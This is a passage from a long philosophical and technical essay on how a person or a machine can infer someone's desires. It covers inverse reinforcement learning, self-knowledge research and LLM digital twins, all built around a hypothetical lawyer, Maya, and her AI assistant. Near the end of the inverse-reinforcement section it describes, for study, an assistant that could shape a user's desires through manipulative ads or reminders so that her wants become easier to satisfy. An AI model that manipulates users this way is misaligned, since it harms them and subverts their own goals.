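The assistant can't work out these weights before it starts interpreting Maya, because they depend on how freely she talks at dinner, whom she wants to please and whether she understood the posts she refused. Like Davidson's interpreter, it has to work all of this out at the same time.

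An ideal interpreter has a further problem that calculating odds can't solve. He already knows everything Maya would say and do. Suppose she would always sincerely say that she wanted to teach, but would always find a reason to refuse any teaching post, however good. Even with all the evidence, he still has to decide whether she wants to teach. Davidson would have him ask which answer makes her words and actions most reasonable as a whole. Dennett would have him ask which answer best predicts her behavior, though one answer might better predict what she says and the other what jobs she takes. Wright's Default View gives her word an advantage, but other evidence can outweigh it.

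None of these specifies how many refusals outweigh a sincere statement. The interpreter can sometimes avoid the conflict by asking more precisely what someone wants to know about Maya. A partner planning next year's cases wants to know whether she prefers teaching to the firm when she has to choose, and her refusals are good evidence that she doesn't. A friend who hears of a teaching job wants to know whether the idea still attracts her, and would do better to go by what she says.

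## Can a machine learn desires by interpreting behaviour?

Engineers who want a machine to work out what someone wants have usually started with the person's behaviour and considered their words later. Their best-known method, inverse reinforcement learning, reverses a common way of training machines. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each possible outcome, and the machine learns by trial and error to earn a high total. In the inverse method, the machine observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who described this in 2000 as "the problem of extracting a reward function given observed optimal behaviour".

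According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. Scientists could use the method to model how people and animals learn, and engineers could use it to give a machine a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine that only has to copy an expert can use any reward function that helps it do so, even if it isn't the right one. But if the machine is supposed to find out what Maya wants, the reward function has to be hers.

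### A relative of radical interpretation

The machine starts with a list of situations, a list of possible actions, and the probability that each action will lead from one situation to another. It also has a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation, or how likely she is to take each action. It tries to infer her rewards from this information. Like Davidson's interpreter, it can do this only by assuming that her actions make some sense given what she wants.

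Davidson's interpreter also has to work out what Maya believes. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by assuming that she knows what her actions will lead to. If she walks into a school, the machine assumes she knows it is a school. It doesn't have to work out what her words mean either, because in most versions she doesn't say anything.

Someone must also decide in advance what counts as an action. A programmer might list "refuses a teaching post" as an action, but if Maya let a deadline pass, it takes some interpretation to say whether she refused the post or forgot about it.

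Davidson's interpreter shares the speaker's surroundings, whereas the machine often has only a record. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that medical records may leave out things the doctor saw. A sensible treatment can then look like a mistake, and the machine may misjudge what the doctor was trying to achieve. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. A charitable interpreter does something similar when he supposes that Maya noticed something he missed.

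### Cake or salad

People don't always pick what they like best, so most methods allow for some randomness. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, on which the probability of choosing an option depends on its reward *R* and on a number *b* that represents how rational the person is:

> probability of an option ∝ exp(*bR*)

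If *b* is 0, she chooses at random. The larger *b* is, the more reliably she chooses the best option. When there are two options, the odds of her choosing the first are exp(*b* × the difference in reward).

Suppose Maya picks cake over salad 80 per cent of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so *b* times the difference in reward must be about 1.39, but we can't work out the difference without knowing *b*.

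| *b* | Reward of cake minus reward of salad | What this implies about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | She prefers cake |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | She prefers cake far more strongly, but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1.39 | She prefers salad, but tends to pick what she likes less |

Watching her eat more lunches would make the figure of 80 per cent more precise, but it would still fit every row.

The first two rows differ only in scale. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a machine that misjudges how randomly someone acts gets all her rewards wrong by the same constant factor. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong value of *b* doesn't affect how the machine ranks her courses of action, as long as that value is positive. This is like the choice of unit, the harmless part of the Jeffrey–Bolker result.

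But it is harmless only if the same *b* applies to everything Maya does. Suppose she is distracted at lunch, so *b* is 0.5, and careful about travel, so *b* is 2. Suppose also that she takes a taxi over a bus 90 per cent of the time. The real strength of her preference is then 2.77 for cake over salad and 1.10 for the taxi over the bus. If the rewards simply add up, she would rather have cake and a bus ride than salad and a taxi. A machine that assumed *b* was 1 throughout would put the differences at 1.39 and 2.20, and order her the salad and the taxi.

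Random mistakes can also be informative, because people make more of them when they value two options almost equally. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than perfect ones. If Maya had cake every day, the machine would learn that she prefers it but not by how much. This works only if her mistakes follow the formula, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are often systematic. If she takes the cake because it is at the front of the counter, she will make the same mistake every day, and the machine will infer that she loves cake.

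### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the third row of the table is an instance of a general problem. They explain a person's behaviour by combining a reward function with a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. Even if the machine already knows what she would do in every situation, and so can learn nothing more by watching her, every possible reward function fits her behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

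Preferring simple explanations may not exclude the absurd combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce both the planner and the reward function, and several absurd accounts of Maya are very simple by this measure.

| Reward function | Planner | What this implies about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Does what Maya does, whatever the rewards | She wants nothing |
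| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward | She always does what she least wants to do |
| A sensible account's rewards, with the signs reversed | That account's planner, modified to seek low rewards | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want |

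Any account that fits Maya's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. The first three contain hardly anything else, so they are about as short as an account can be. The fourth is only two minus signs longer than the sensible account.

The sensible account is probably longer than the first three, because it has to cover how strongly each bias affects her and when. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. An account of someone's desires would have to include the size of this effect for her and the reason it was larger for chocolate than for wine.

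Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. But they would first have to know which account was sensible.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. But it does matter which account of Maya a machine uses, even though they all predict the same behaviour. A machine that accepted the sensible account might help her find a school, while one that accepted the reversed account might try to keep her out of one.

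More information about what happens inside a person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which will win unless he has four tens. That is unlikely, but he is betting very confidently. She stays in. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. But one would first have to know which of her variables stood for the cards, which is the problem Chalmers raised about reading an AI system's attitudes from its mechanism.

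### Charity as an assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which it can't get from observation alone. They think people must share such assumptions, because we constantly judge one another's desires and mistakes, and we often agree. These assumptions serve much the same purpose as Davidson's principle of charity.

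But the machine can't just look for the account that makes Maya most rational. That might well be the second one in the table, on which she wants to do exactly what she does and so never makes a mistake. To exclude it, the machine needs the other part of charity, which requires it to attribute to Maya many of the desires other people have. She might want money, interesting work or the company of teenagers, but it would be very odd if she wanted to misread the pension terms. Once the machine attributes ordinary desires to her, it has to conclude that she sometimes fails to satisfy them.

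Armstrong and Mindermann write as if Maya has a true reward function that her behaviour can't reveal. An interpretivist would say that the reversed account was never a serious rival, because a state that never made sense of anything she did wouldn't be a desire. On this view, their result shows that nobody can attribute desires without charity, not that desires are hidden.

This answer may satisfy a philosopher, but an engineer still has to give the machine a precise version of charity. People don't agree on one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Two charitable observers could agree that Maya doesn't secretly hate everything she pursues, but disagree about why she turns down badly paid teaching posts. One might think she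 prefers security, and the other that an exaggerated fear of poverty keeps her from what she wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more definite kind of charity, based on "resource rationality". The machine would assume that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. Acting from habit, for example, saves the effort of making a new plan. The machine would also give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer, so a refusal Maya typed between meetings would count for less than one she had considered all weekend.

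This seems enough to rule out the reversed account, since being short of time doesn't make people reliably choose what they like least. It helps the two observers less, because they would need to know what Maya was attending to when she refused. Armstrong and Mindermann had also considered the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply.

Misjudging someone's attention can make a mistake look like a desire. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) compares ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that drivers notice everything, with a model in which their attention is limited. If a simulated driver crosses a patch of ice without seeing it, the ordinary method could explain this by adding a reward for driving over ice, which might make the driver appear to like it.

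### What a wrong model of a person costs

Suppose Maya does choose according to the formula with a positive *b*. Skalse and Abate show that the machine could then learn from her behaviour how she ranks every course of action open to her in her present circumstances. If she always chose perfectly instead, the machine could usually learn only which courses of action were best. Even the full ranking may not apply once her circumstances change.

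Suppose Maya does some supply teaching. Each morning, she has to accept or refuse work before she knows whether she will get a quiet class or a rowdy one, and the two are equally likely. From how often she accepts, the machine works out that a day's teaching is worth 5 to her on average. Her choices so far don't show whether she values a quiet class at 10 and a rowdy one at 0, the other way round, or both at 5. If nine classes in ten are rowdy next year, a day's teaching will be worth an average of 1 to her in the first case, 9 in the second and 5 in the third.

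Watching her in more varied circumstances would help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that what a machine learns can be transferable if the environments differ enough. But as with Maya's well-paid offer or trial lesson, those circumstances may never arise.

The machine may also have the wrong model of her. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the machine will still produce a definite answer, which need not be her own reward function. Skalse and Abate measure the possible error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all courses of action alike, to 1, the greatest possible difference. If the machine is even slightly wrong about what her actions lead to, or about how much less she values later rewards, they can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

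An artificial example shows why. Suppose Maya values a reward next year at 90 per cent of the same reward now. A reward of 90 for starting a course and a penalty of 100 for ending it a year later would cancel out, so adding both to her reward function wouldn't affect anything she did. A machine that put the figure at 95 per cent would calculate their combined value as −5, or as −5,000 if both were a thousand times larger.

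Nobody is likely to have desires like these. The theorem describes the worst case, and a machine with reasonable expectations about what people want could often avoid it, so charity is useful here too. But large errors also occur in practice. Skalse and Abate mention 2021 experiments in which Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrong models of people led to such errors and better models reduced them.

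Most of these methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and considers people who are still finding out what they like. Maya is one of them, since she has hardly taught. If she accepted more and more supply work over the spring, a machine that treated her way of choosing as fixed would average her early doubts with her later enthusiasm.

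### Learning from what people say

The machine could clear up much of this by asking Maya whether she prefers quiet classes, and whether she would still go if nearly all of them were rowdy. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than either has alone, provided they are ambiguous in different ways. Most of the data sources they study are ambiguous in similar ways as long as circumstances stay the same, so a question about circumstances that haven't arisen is especially useful.

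But Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to speech too, because what Maya says is also part of her behaviour. A machine that accepted the reversed account could explain "I want to teach" as the remark of someone who dreads teaching and always says whatever will get her more of it. To learn from her words, the machine has to assume that she usually tries to tell the truth and usually knows what she wants. First-person authority would then be one of its starting assumptions, not something it had discovered about her.

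Language models make it easier to supply such assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that these models have learned roughly how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest", so a machine needn't work out these concepts from people's choices. The models' training text also contains many examples of people explaining one another's behaviour, from which they have probably learned much of the charity people ordinarily use in interpreting each other. Someone still has to decide to treat those explanations as mostly right, but anyone who learns to interpret people by listening to others relies on the same assumption.

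Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a reward function is the right thing to look for. A single scale of reward implies that Maya either prefers one of two options or values them equally. They propose modelling a decision in three steps: the person judges her options by separate values, such as usefulness, security and interest, then weighs these values against one another, if she can, and then acts. Inverse reinforcement learning would have assigned a number to each of Maya's options in March, but a machine that used this model could represent her as having judged teaching more useful and the firm more secure without yet having weighed one against the other.

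A choice rarely shows which values were behind it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from a dataset in which people compared a language model's answers. Someone had typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asked for the question in English. The other was longer and asked what "flurk" and "glooben" meant. The person comparing them preferred the longer answer, and explained in writing that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, one might have guessed that the person preferred the longer answer because it was more detailed.

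Bell and colleagues therefore use people's stated reasons to draw up principles for AI systems. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle. The researchers then group similar principles, summarize each group, and keep the summaries that best predict which answers people preferred. They also add principles drawn from people's general statements about how AI should behave, because people seldom comment on things that rarely go wrong. Similarly, Maya may never mention that she wants an honest employer if she has always had one. Survey participants preferred the resulting list to one inferred from choices alone. This is encouraging, though people might like a list that doesn't accurately describe why they chose as they did.

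Stated reasons can also be wrong. As Davidson noted, people have less authority about why they want something, so Maya might say that she refused a post because of the journey when the real reason was the salary. Checking reasons against choices, as Bell and colleagues do, should catch some of these errors. But it might also discard a principle that someone sincerely accepts but often fails to live up to, such as the father's commitment to being patient with his children.

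Even an accurate list of someone's principles needs interpreting. Suppose Maya tells her assistant to help her get into teaching and not to let her do anything reckless, and a school then offers her a post at half her salary. Her instructions don't settle whether the assistant should help her accept it. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that such cases are common in training AI systems. He cites Buyl and colleagues, who found that in much of the data used for this training, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. Someone then has to judge which answer is better, and the final data don't show how they decided.

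Razeghi compares this with interpreting a text, where readers understand each part in light of the whole and revise their view of the whole as they go. Davidson's interpreter works in much the same way, but he has to find out what Maya's words mean, whereas her assistant knows what "reckless" means and has to decide whether it applies to this job. It could ask her, go ahead with the application, or refuse. Razeghi adds that researchers can miss such decisions if they test a system only on ready-made answers, because in a real conversation its earlier replies affect what the person says next.

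This influence also makes it harder to learn desires from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. Suppose the assistant reminds Maya about her pension every morning, and she turns down the next teaching post. Her refusal could mean that she now cares more about security, or that she wants to teach as much as ever but the reminders have made her worse at pursuing it. If the assistant assigns even a small probability to such changes in her behaviour reflecting real desires, it may predict that it can satisfy her better by making her want something easy to provide than by helping her find a school.

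## Who predicts a person better, the person or a machine?

Maya thinks she would accept the right teaching post, and her assistant predicts that she will refuse every one. Psychologists have studied for decades how people misjudge themselves, and researchers have more recently tested how well machines predict what a particular person will say or do. The results are hard to combine into a single verdict because most tests of machines count the person's own answer as correct.

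### Mistakes about reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

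In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorizing a related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word (Tide, for the detergent) from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some words no student reported an influence, and for others the number who reported one was more than double the number the pairs had probably influenced.

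The right answer in these studies came from comparing groups or positions, so it didn't depend on what anyone said. Such comparisons are a good way to identify causes, but only for groups. Some students would have said "Tide" anyway, and the experiment can't show which ones. Maya's assistant has the records of only one life, so it is less able to discover such influences on her than a psychologist with 81 students is to discover them in the group.

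Outsiders don't automatically do better either. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they predicted what would influence people no more accurately than the people themselves reported it. They found the effect of position by accident, after trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. They also describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which people were less likely to help someone in distress if other witnesses were present. The participants denied that the other witnesses had affected them. Latané and Darley described the experiments to other people, who predicted that witnesses would make no difference.

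The shoppers were wrong about the stockings and about why they chose as they did, but they were presumably right about which pair they thought was best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that these findings concern the unconscious sources of people's decisions and leave open how well people know their current states of mind. It quotes Wilson, who conceded in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when "the conscious self" produces them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics who cite the stockings have mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal. This fits Davidson's view that people have less authority about why they want something than about whether they want it.

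### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, came closer to showing that individuals were mistaken. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

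Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting participants who said only afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to no more than 26 per cent. They did better when they had unlimited time to choose, but no better when the two women looked very different. They explained choices they hadn't made as confidently, and in as much detail, as choices they had. Some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as liking the woman's smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

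Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted or smelled two varieties, chose one, and then sampled what they thought was their choice again, but the researchers had secretly switched the contents. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the researchers had replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

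Here, people's answers were checked against the choices they had made moments earlier. By that standard, many people were wrong about which option they had chosen, and therefore about why they had chosen it. It is less clear that they were wrong about what attracted them, because someone who slightly prefers one face may find the other quite attractive on a second look. Johansson and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't assume everyday choices involve detailed intentions. Choices with more at stake may be different. For example, Maya would surely notice if she applied to a school and got an offer from a bank.

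But the experiments do suggest a problem with asking people to confirm what a machine has inferred about them. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells Maya that she refused Bexhill School because of the salary. She might believe it and fluently explain why the salary mattered. Her explanation would be poor evidence that the assistant was right.

### Ideal partners and actual ones

People may also be wrong about what they would like if they had it. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted each of 35 traits in an ideal partner. They also asked them to rate the traits of a particular person, such as their current partner, and how romantically interested they were in that person.

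People were more interested in those who matched their ideals. The strength of the connection was 0.37, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. But nearly everyone wants an honest and supportive partner, so this figure partly reflects people's liking for those they think well of. When Eastwick and colleagues corrected for the average rating of each trait, the connection fell to 0.19. When they included both the individual's ideals and the average person's ideals in a single calculation, matching the individual's own ideals had an effect of 0.11, and matching the average ideals had an effect of 0.34.

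Some traits mattered more than people said. People ranked "a good lover" 12th among the traits they wanted, but it was the best predictor of their interest. Women ranked "sexy" 23rd, but it was the fifth-best predictor of theirs. Another possible explanation is that people think their partner is a good lover because they are in love.

Eastwick and colleagues checked one kind of self-report against another, treating participants' own ratings of how interested they were in someone as correct. They assumed that people know whether they are attracted to a particular person, and tested whether people know what generally attracts them.

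A smaller part of the study came closer to testing a forecast. Participants described their ideals and answered again about three and a half months later. The corrected connection between ideals and interest was 0.24 for those who had found a partner in the meantime, the same as for people in steady relationships, and 0.01 for those who were still single. So ideals can help predict whom a person will like, but only a little, and perhaps not at all until a relationship begins.

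Mistakes about causes, future liking and present desire have different consequences for Maya's statement that she wants to teach.

| What Maya is mistaken about | Example | Is she wrong about wanting to teach? |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | She blames the journey for a refusal that was really due to the salary | No |
| Her future liking | She expects to enjoy the classroom, but would hate it | Only if wanting something depends on whether one would enjoy it, as Marcus thinks |
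| Her present desire | She says that teaching attracts her, but nothing in her thoughts, feelings or conduct bears this out | Yes |

The stocking and word-pair experiments are good evidence that people make mistakes about causes, and the partner study is some evidence that they make mistakes about what they will like in the future. None of these experiments shows that people are often wrong about whether something attracts them now.

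### Interpreting oneself

Some philosophers would expect people to make such mistakes, because they think we discover our own attitudes by interpreting ourselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers proposes that the mind has a single "mindreading" system, which evolved to make sense of other people and which we also use on ourselves. It combines what we see, hear and feel, including the words we silently say to ourselves, with what we know about the situation, and produces a judgement such as "I want to teach".

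Knappik (2015) explains in *Self-knowledge about attitudes* that the interpreting usually happens unconsciously, so the judgement can seem immediate to the person who makes it. When the system lacks good evidence, it may default to whatever would normally explain such behaviour. This would explain why the students said they had thought of Tide because it was a famous brand. It would also explain Latané and Darley's finding that participants and outsiders made the same mistake, since both would have been using the same theory of why people help.

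On Krista Lawlor's account, the person plays a more deliberate part. Katherine doesn't know whether she wants another child, and she has to work out, partly by imagination, whether her thoughts express a longing or only an idle daydream. The encyclopedia cites in support the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Elizabeth Dunn, who say that people can detect hidden motives by vividly imagining a future situation and noticing how they feel. On Lawlor's view, Maya could misjudge what she wants by imagining a seminar with six keen pupils instead of a Friday afternoon with thirty tired ones.

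If Carruthers or Lawlor is right, Maya and her assistant infer what she wants in much the same way, but from different evidence. She has her feelings and silent thoughts, while the assistant has ten years of records, and only testing could show which of them does better. But the experiments don't establish that either philosopher is right. Even if people knew their desires directly and had to guess only at the causes, they would still give the wrong explanation for choosing the stockings.

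Critics such as Sydney Shoemaker and Richard Moran reply that a rational agent doesn't normally have to infer her own attitudes. Knappik thinks they and the interpretationists can both be partly right. Suppose someone asks Maya whether she is going to apply, and the thought "I'll apply" comes to her without deliberation. On Knappik's view, the thought expresses an intention she already had, and she learns of the intention by interpreting the thought. She is interpreting herself, but not observing herself as a stranger would. The assistant can interpret the same thought only if she tells it what she was thinking.

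### Simulating a thousand people

In 2024, researchers reported that AI simulations of about a thousand people reproduced their survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This figure is the machine's accuracy divided by the people's own, so if people repeat 80 per cent of their earlier answers and a machine matches 68 per cent of them, the result is 85 per cent. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) seems to mistake this ratio for plain accuracy.

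Park, Zou and colleagues have since revised their study, using a much newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played games in which they could share or keep real money. They repeated the survey and games two weeks later. The model received information about each person, excluding the answers it had to predict, and responded as that person.

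| Predictor | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The most common answer, or the average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Another model, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.24 |
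| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, an answer counted as right if it matched what the person had said the first time. The ratio of 72.8 to 79.5 is about 92 per cent, so the simulations seem to have improved since 2024. Knowing more about the person helped. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions, and enough information to infer about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

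For the games, predictions were checked against what people did with real money, and the interviews and surveys didn't improve them. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than someone who assumed that every participant would make the average choice. It predicted that people would maximize their earnings more than they did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they will act when money or their reputation is at stake. This is a reason to doubt the assistant's prediction of what Maya will do when a school offers her a job. But the assistant has data on ten years of her spending, and the simulations had no comparable data on their participants.

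The amount of data a machine has about a person may affect its accuracy less than one would expect. When Park and colleagues gave the model only the interviews, it matched 69.4 per cent of the survey answers. When they randomly deleted four-fifths of each interview, it still matched 67.1 per cent.

### Digital twins

A "digital twin" is a similar simulation of a particular person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) published more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions so that other researchers could build twins of them. In an early test, the twins were 72 per cent accurate in predicting held-back answers, which is 88 per cent of the people's own consistency.

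Many of the same researchers then gave the twins a harder test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the original participants to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including how likely they were to apply for a particular job. The researchers again scored each twin against the person's own answers. If Maya put her chance of applying at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin put it at 6, the twin would be off by one-sixth of the scale and score about 83 per cent.

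| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy scores are respectable, but a twin can score well without any information about the person it models. If most people answer 4, 5 or 6, a twin that always answers 5 will be within one point of most people. The correlation shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers, and 0.20 is about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. Building the twins from people's answers to 500 questions improved the correlation somewhat, but didn't make them significantly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. Eastwick and colleagues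 found something similar without using machines. In their work, the average person's ideals predicted an individual's attraction better than the individual's own ideals did.

Park and colleagues found results more favourable to machines. They confirmed that a simulation built from demographic facts resembles a generic person more than the individual. But their simulation built from interviews and surveys matched the individual's answers 73 per cent of the time, and a generic simulation's answers only 64 per cent. The interviews or the newer model may explain the better result, or the test may have been easier, because the model used survey answers to predict other survey answers.

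*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (September 2026) adds reasons for caution. Twins that do well on existing studies may do worse on new questions, and the models' training data may already include some of the classic experiments. People's answers also vary with context, which limits how closely any twin can match them.

### Predicting what patients would choose

When patients are too ill to make decisions, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Researchers can't check the relative's answer with such a patient, so they use hypothetical cases with people who can still decide. For example, they ask a patient whether she would want a ventilator if a stroke left her in a coma, and separately ask her relative to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, which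 compared 19,526 pairs of answers. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites that review for the claim that accuracy rarely exceeds 68 per cent. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71 per cent in studies of dementia and similar conditions, with individual results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent.

In September 2025, Starke and colleagues published *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, which describes the first working predictor of this kind to use machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and reached an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. They say this is about as good as the usual figures for relatives, but a difference of two or three points means little when the patients and questions are different. The predictor could be more accurate than relatives but not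 more accurate than the patients, because their own answers were the standard.

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on a more ambitious predictor, which would be a language model trained on a patient's own writings and records. They had not yet published a test of it.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes much further in the machines' favour, claiming that relatives do no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with 68 per cent if chance means tossing a coin, but it could be true if chance means always guessing the most common preference. If 70 per cent of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always guessed "refuse" would be right 70 per cent of the time. The same article cites a finding that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of what a patient wanted last year could be wrong about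 what she wants now.

In one of the dementia studies, relatives predicted better after hearing the patient discuss her values with a researcher. A machine would presumably benefit from the same conversation, but it would then be relying on the patient's account of herself.

### Who marks the answers?

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) treats people's responses as the "gold standard" and counts any difference between a twin and its original as the twin's error. This makes sense if the aim is to replace a survey. But suppose Maya tells anyone who asks that she wants to teach, and she is wrong. The test would mark a twin that answered "no" as wrong, even though it was right about her desire, and would mark a twin that repeated her mistake as correct. High scores on such tests show that a machine can predict what people say about themselves, but they can't show that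 it is more accurate than they are.

A machine could match a person's answers more often than the person does, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose Maya has a settled opinion on every yes-or-no question in a survey, but carelessly gives the opposite answer one time in ten. If she takes the survey twice, her answers will agree about 82 per cent of the time. A machine that always gave her settled opinion would match 90 per cent of her answers on either occasion. So a machine that agreed with Maya more often than she agreed with herself might be tracking her settled opinions rather than her answers on a particular day. None of the models that Park and colleagues tested on the survey agreed with people more often than they agreed with themselves. Even if one had, it would have shown only that the model could predict what people usually say, which doesn't help if what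 they usually say is wrong.

Tests against later conduct would be more informative. The money games are a step in this direction. People's first choices predicted their later choices better than the simulations predicted their first choices. But the participants were not asked to forecast their choices. They were repeating a choice they had already made and may have remembered, whereas the model had no data on how they had played. In a fair comparison, the person and the machine would both make their predictions before the result was available to either.

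For medical decisions, Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose the ability to decide. Researchers could predict these patients' choices from earlier data, then compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before they lose that ability and, if they recover, afterwards. This would test the predictions against decisions the patients actually faced. The test would still be imperfect, because a serious illness can change what someone wants. A patient who is glad to have had a treatment might sincerely have refused it a month earlier.

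In a similar test for Maya's case, several hundred lawyers who say they want to teach could predict whether they would accept a teaching post and how much they would enjoy it, and a machine could make the same predictions from their records. Some would then receive real offers, and those who accepted would teach for a term. If the machine predicted acceptances better than the lawyers did, that would be a good reason to trust its forecast about Maya. It wouldn't show that the lawyers who refused had never wanted to teach, since some might have refused for fear of being bad at it. If the machine also predicted their enjoyment better, Marcus would say that it knew better than they did what they wanted, though others would say that it knew only what they would like.

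The researchers could also ask the lawyers, after a term in the classroom and some time to reflect, what they now think they wanted at the start. This judgement would draw on experience that neither they nor the machine had before. But people can readily defend choices they never made, so the researchers should hide the machine's predictions until the lawyers have answered.

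## Is a better predictor entitled to disbelieve the person?

Suppose researchers ran the trial with several hundred lawyers, and the machine predicted nearly every refusal, while the lawyers were often wrong about what they would do. Maya's assistant runs on the same machine. She says she wants to teach, and it predicts that she will refuse the next post too. Whether or not the assistant may do anything about this, it has to decide whether to believe her and what to tell her.

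### From refusals to desires

The trial would show that the machine predicts refusals well. Concluding that Maya doesn't want to teach would also require knowing why she refuses.

| Why Maya refuses | Does she want to teach? | What would probably change her answer |
|---|---|---|
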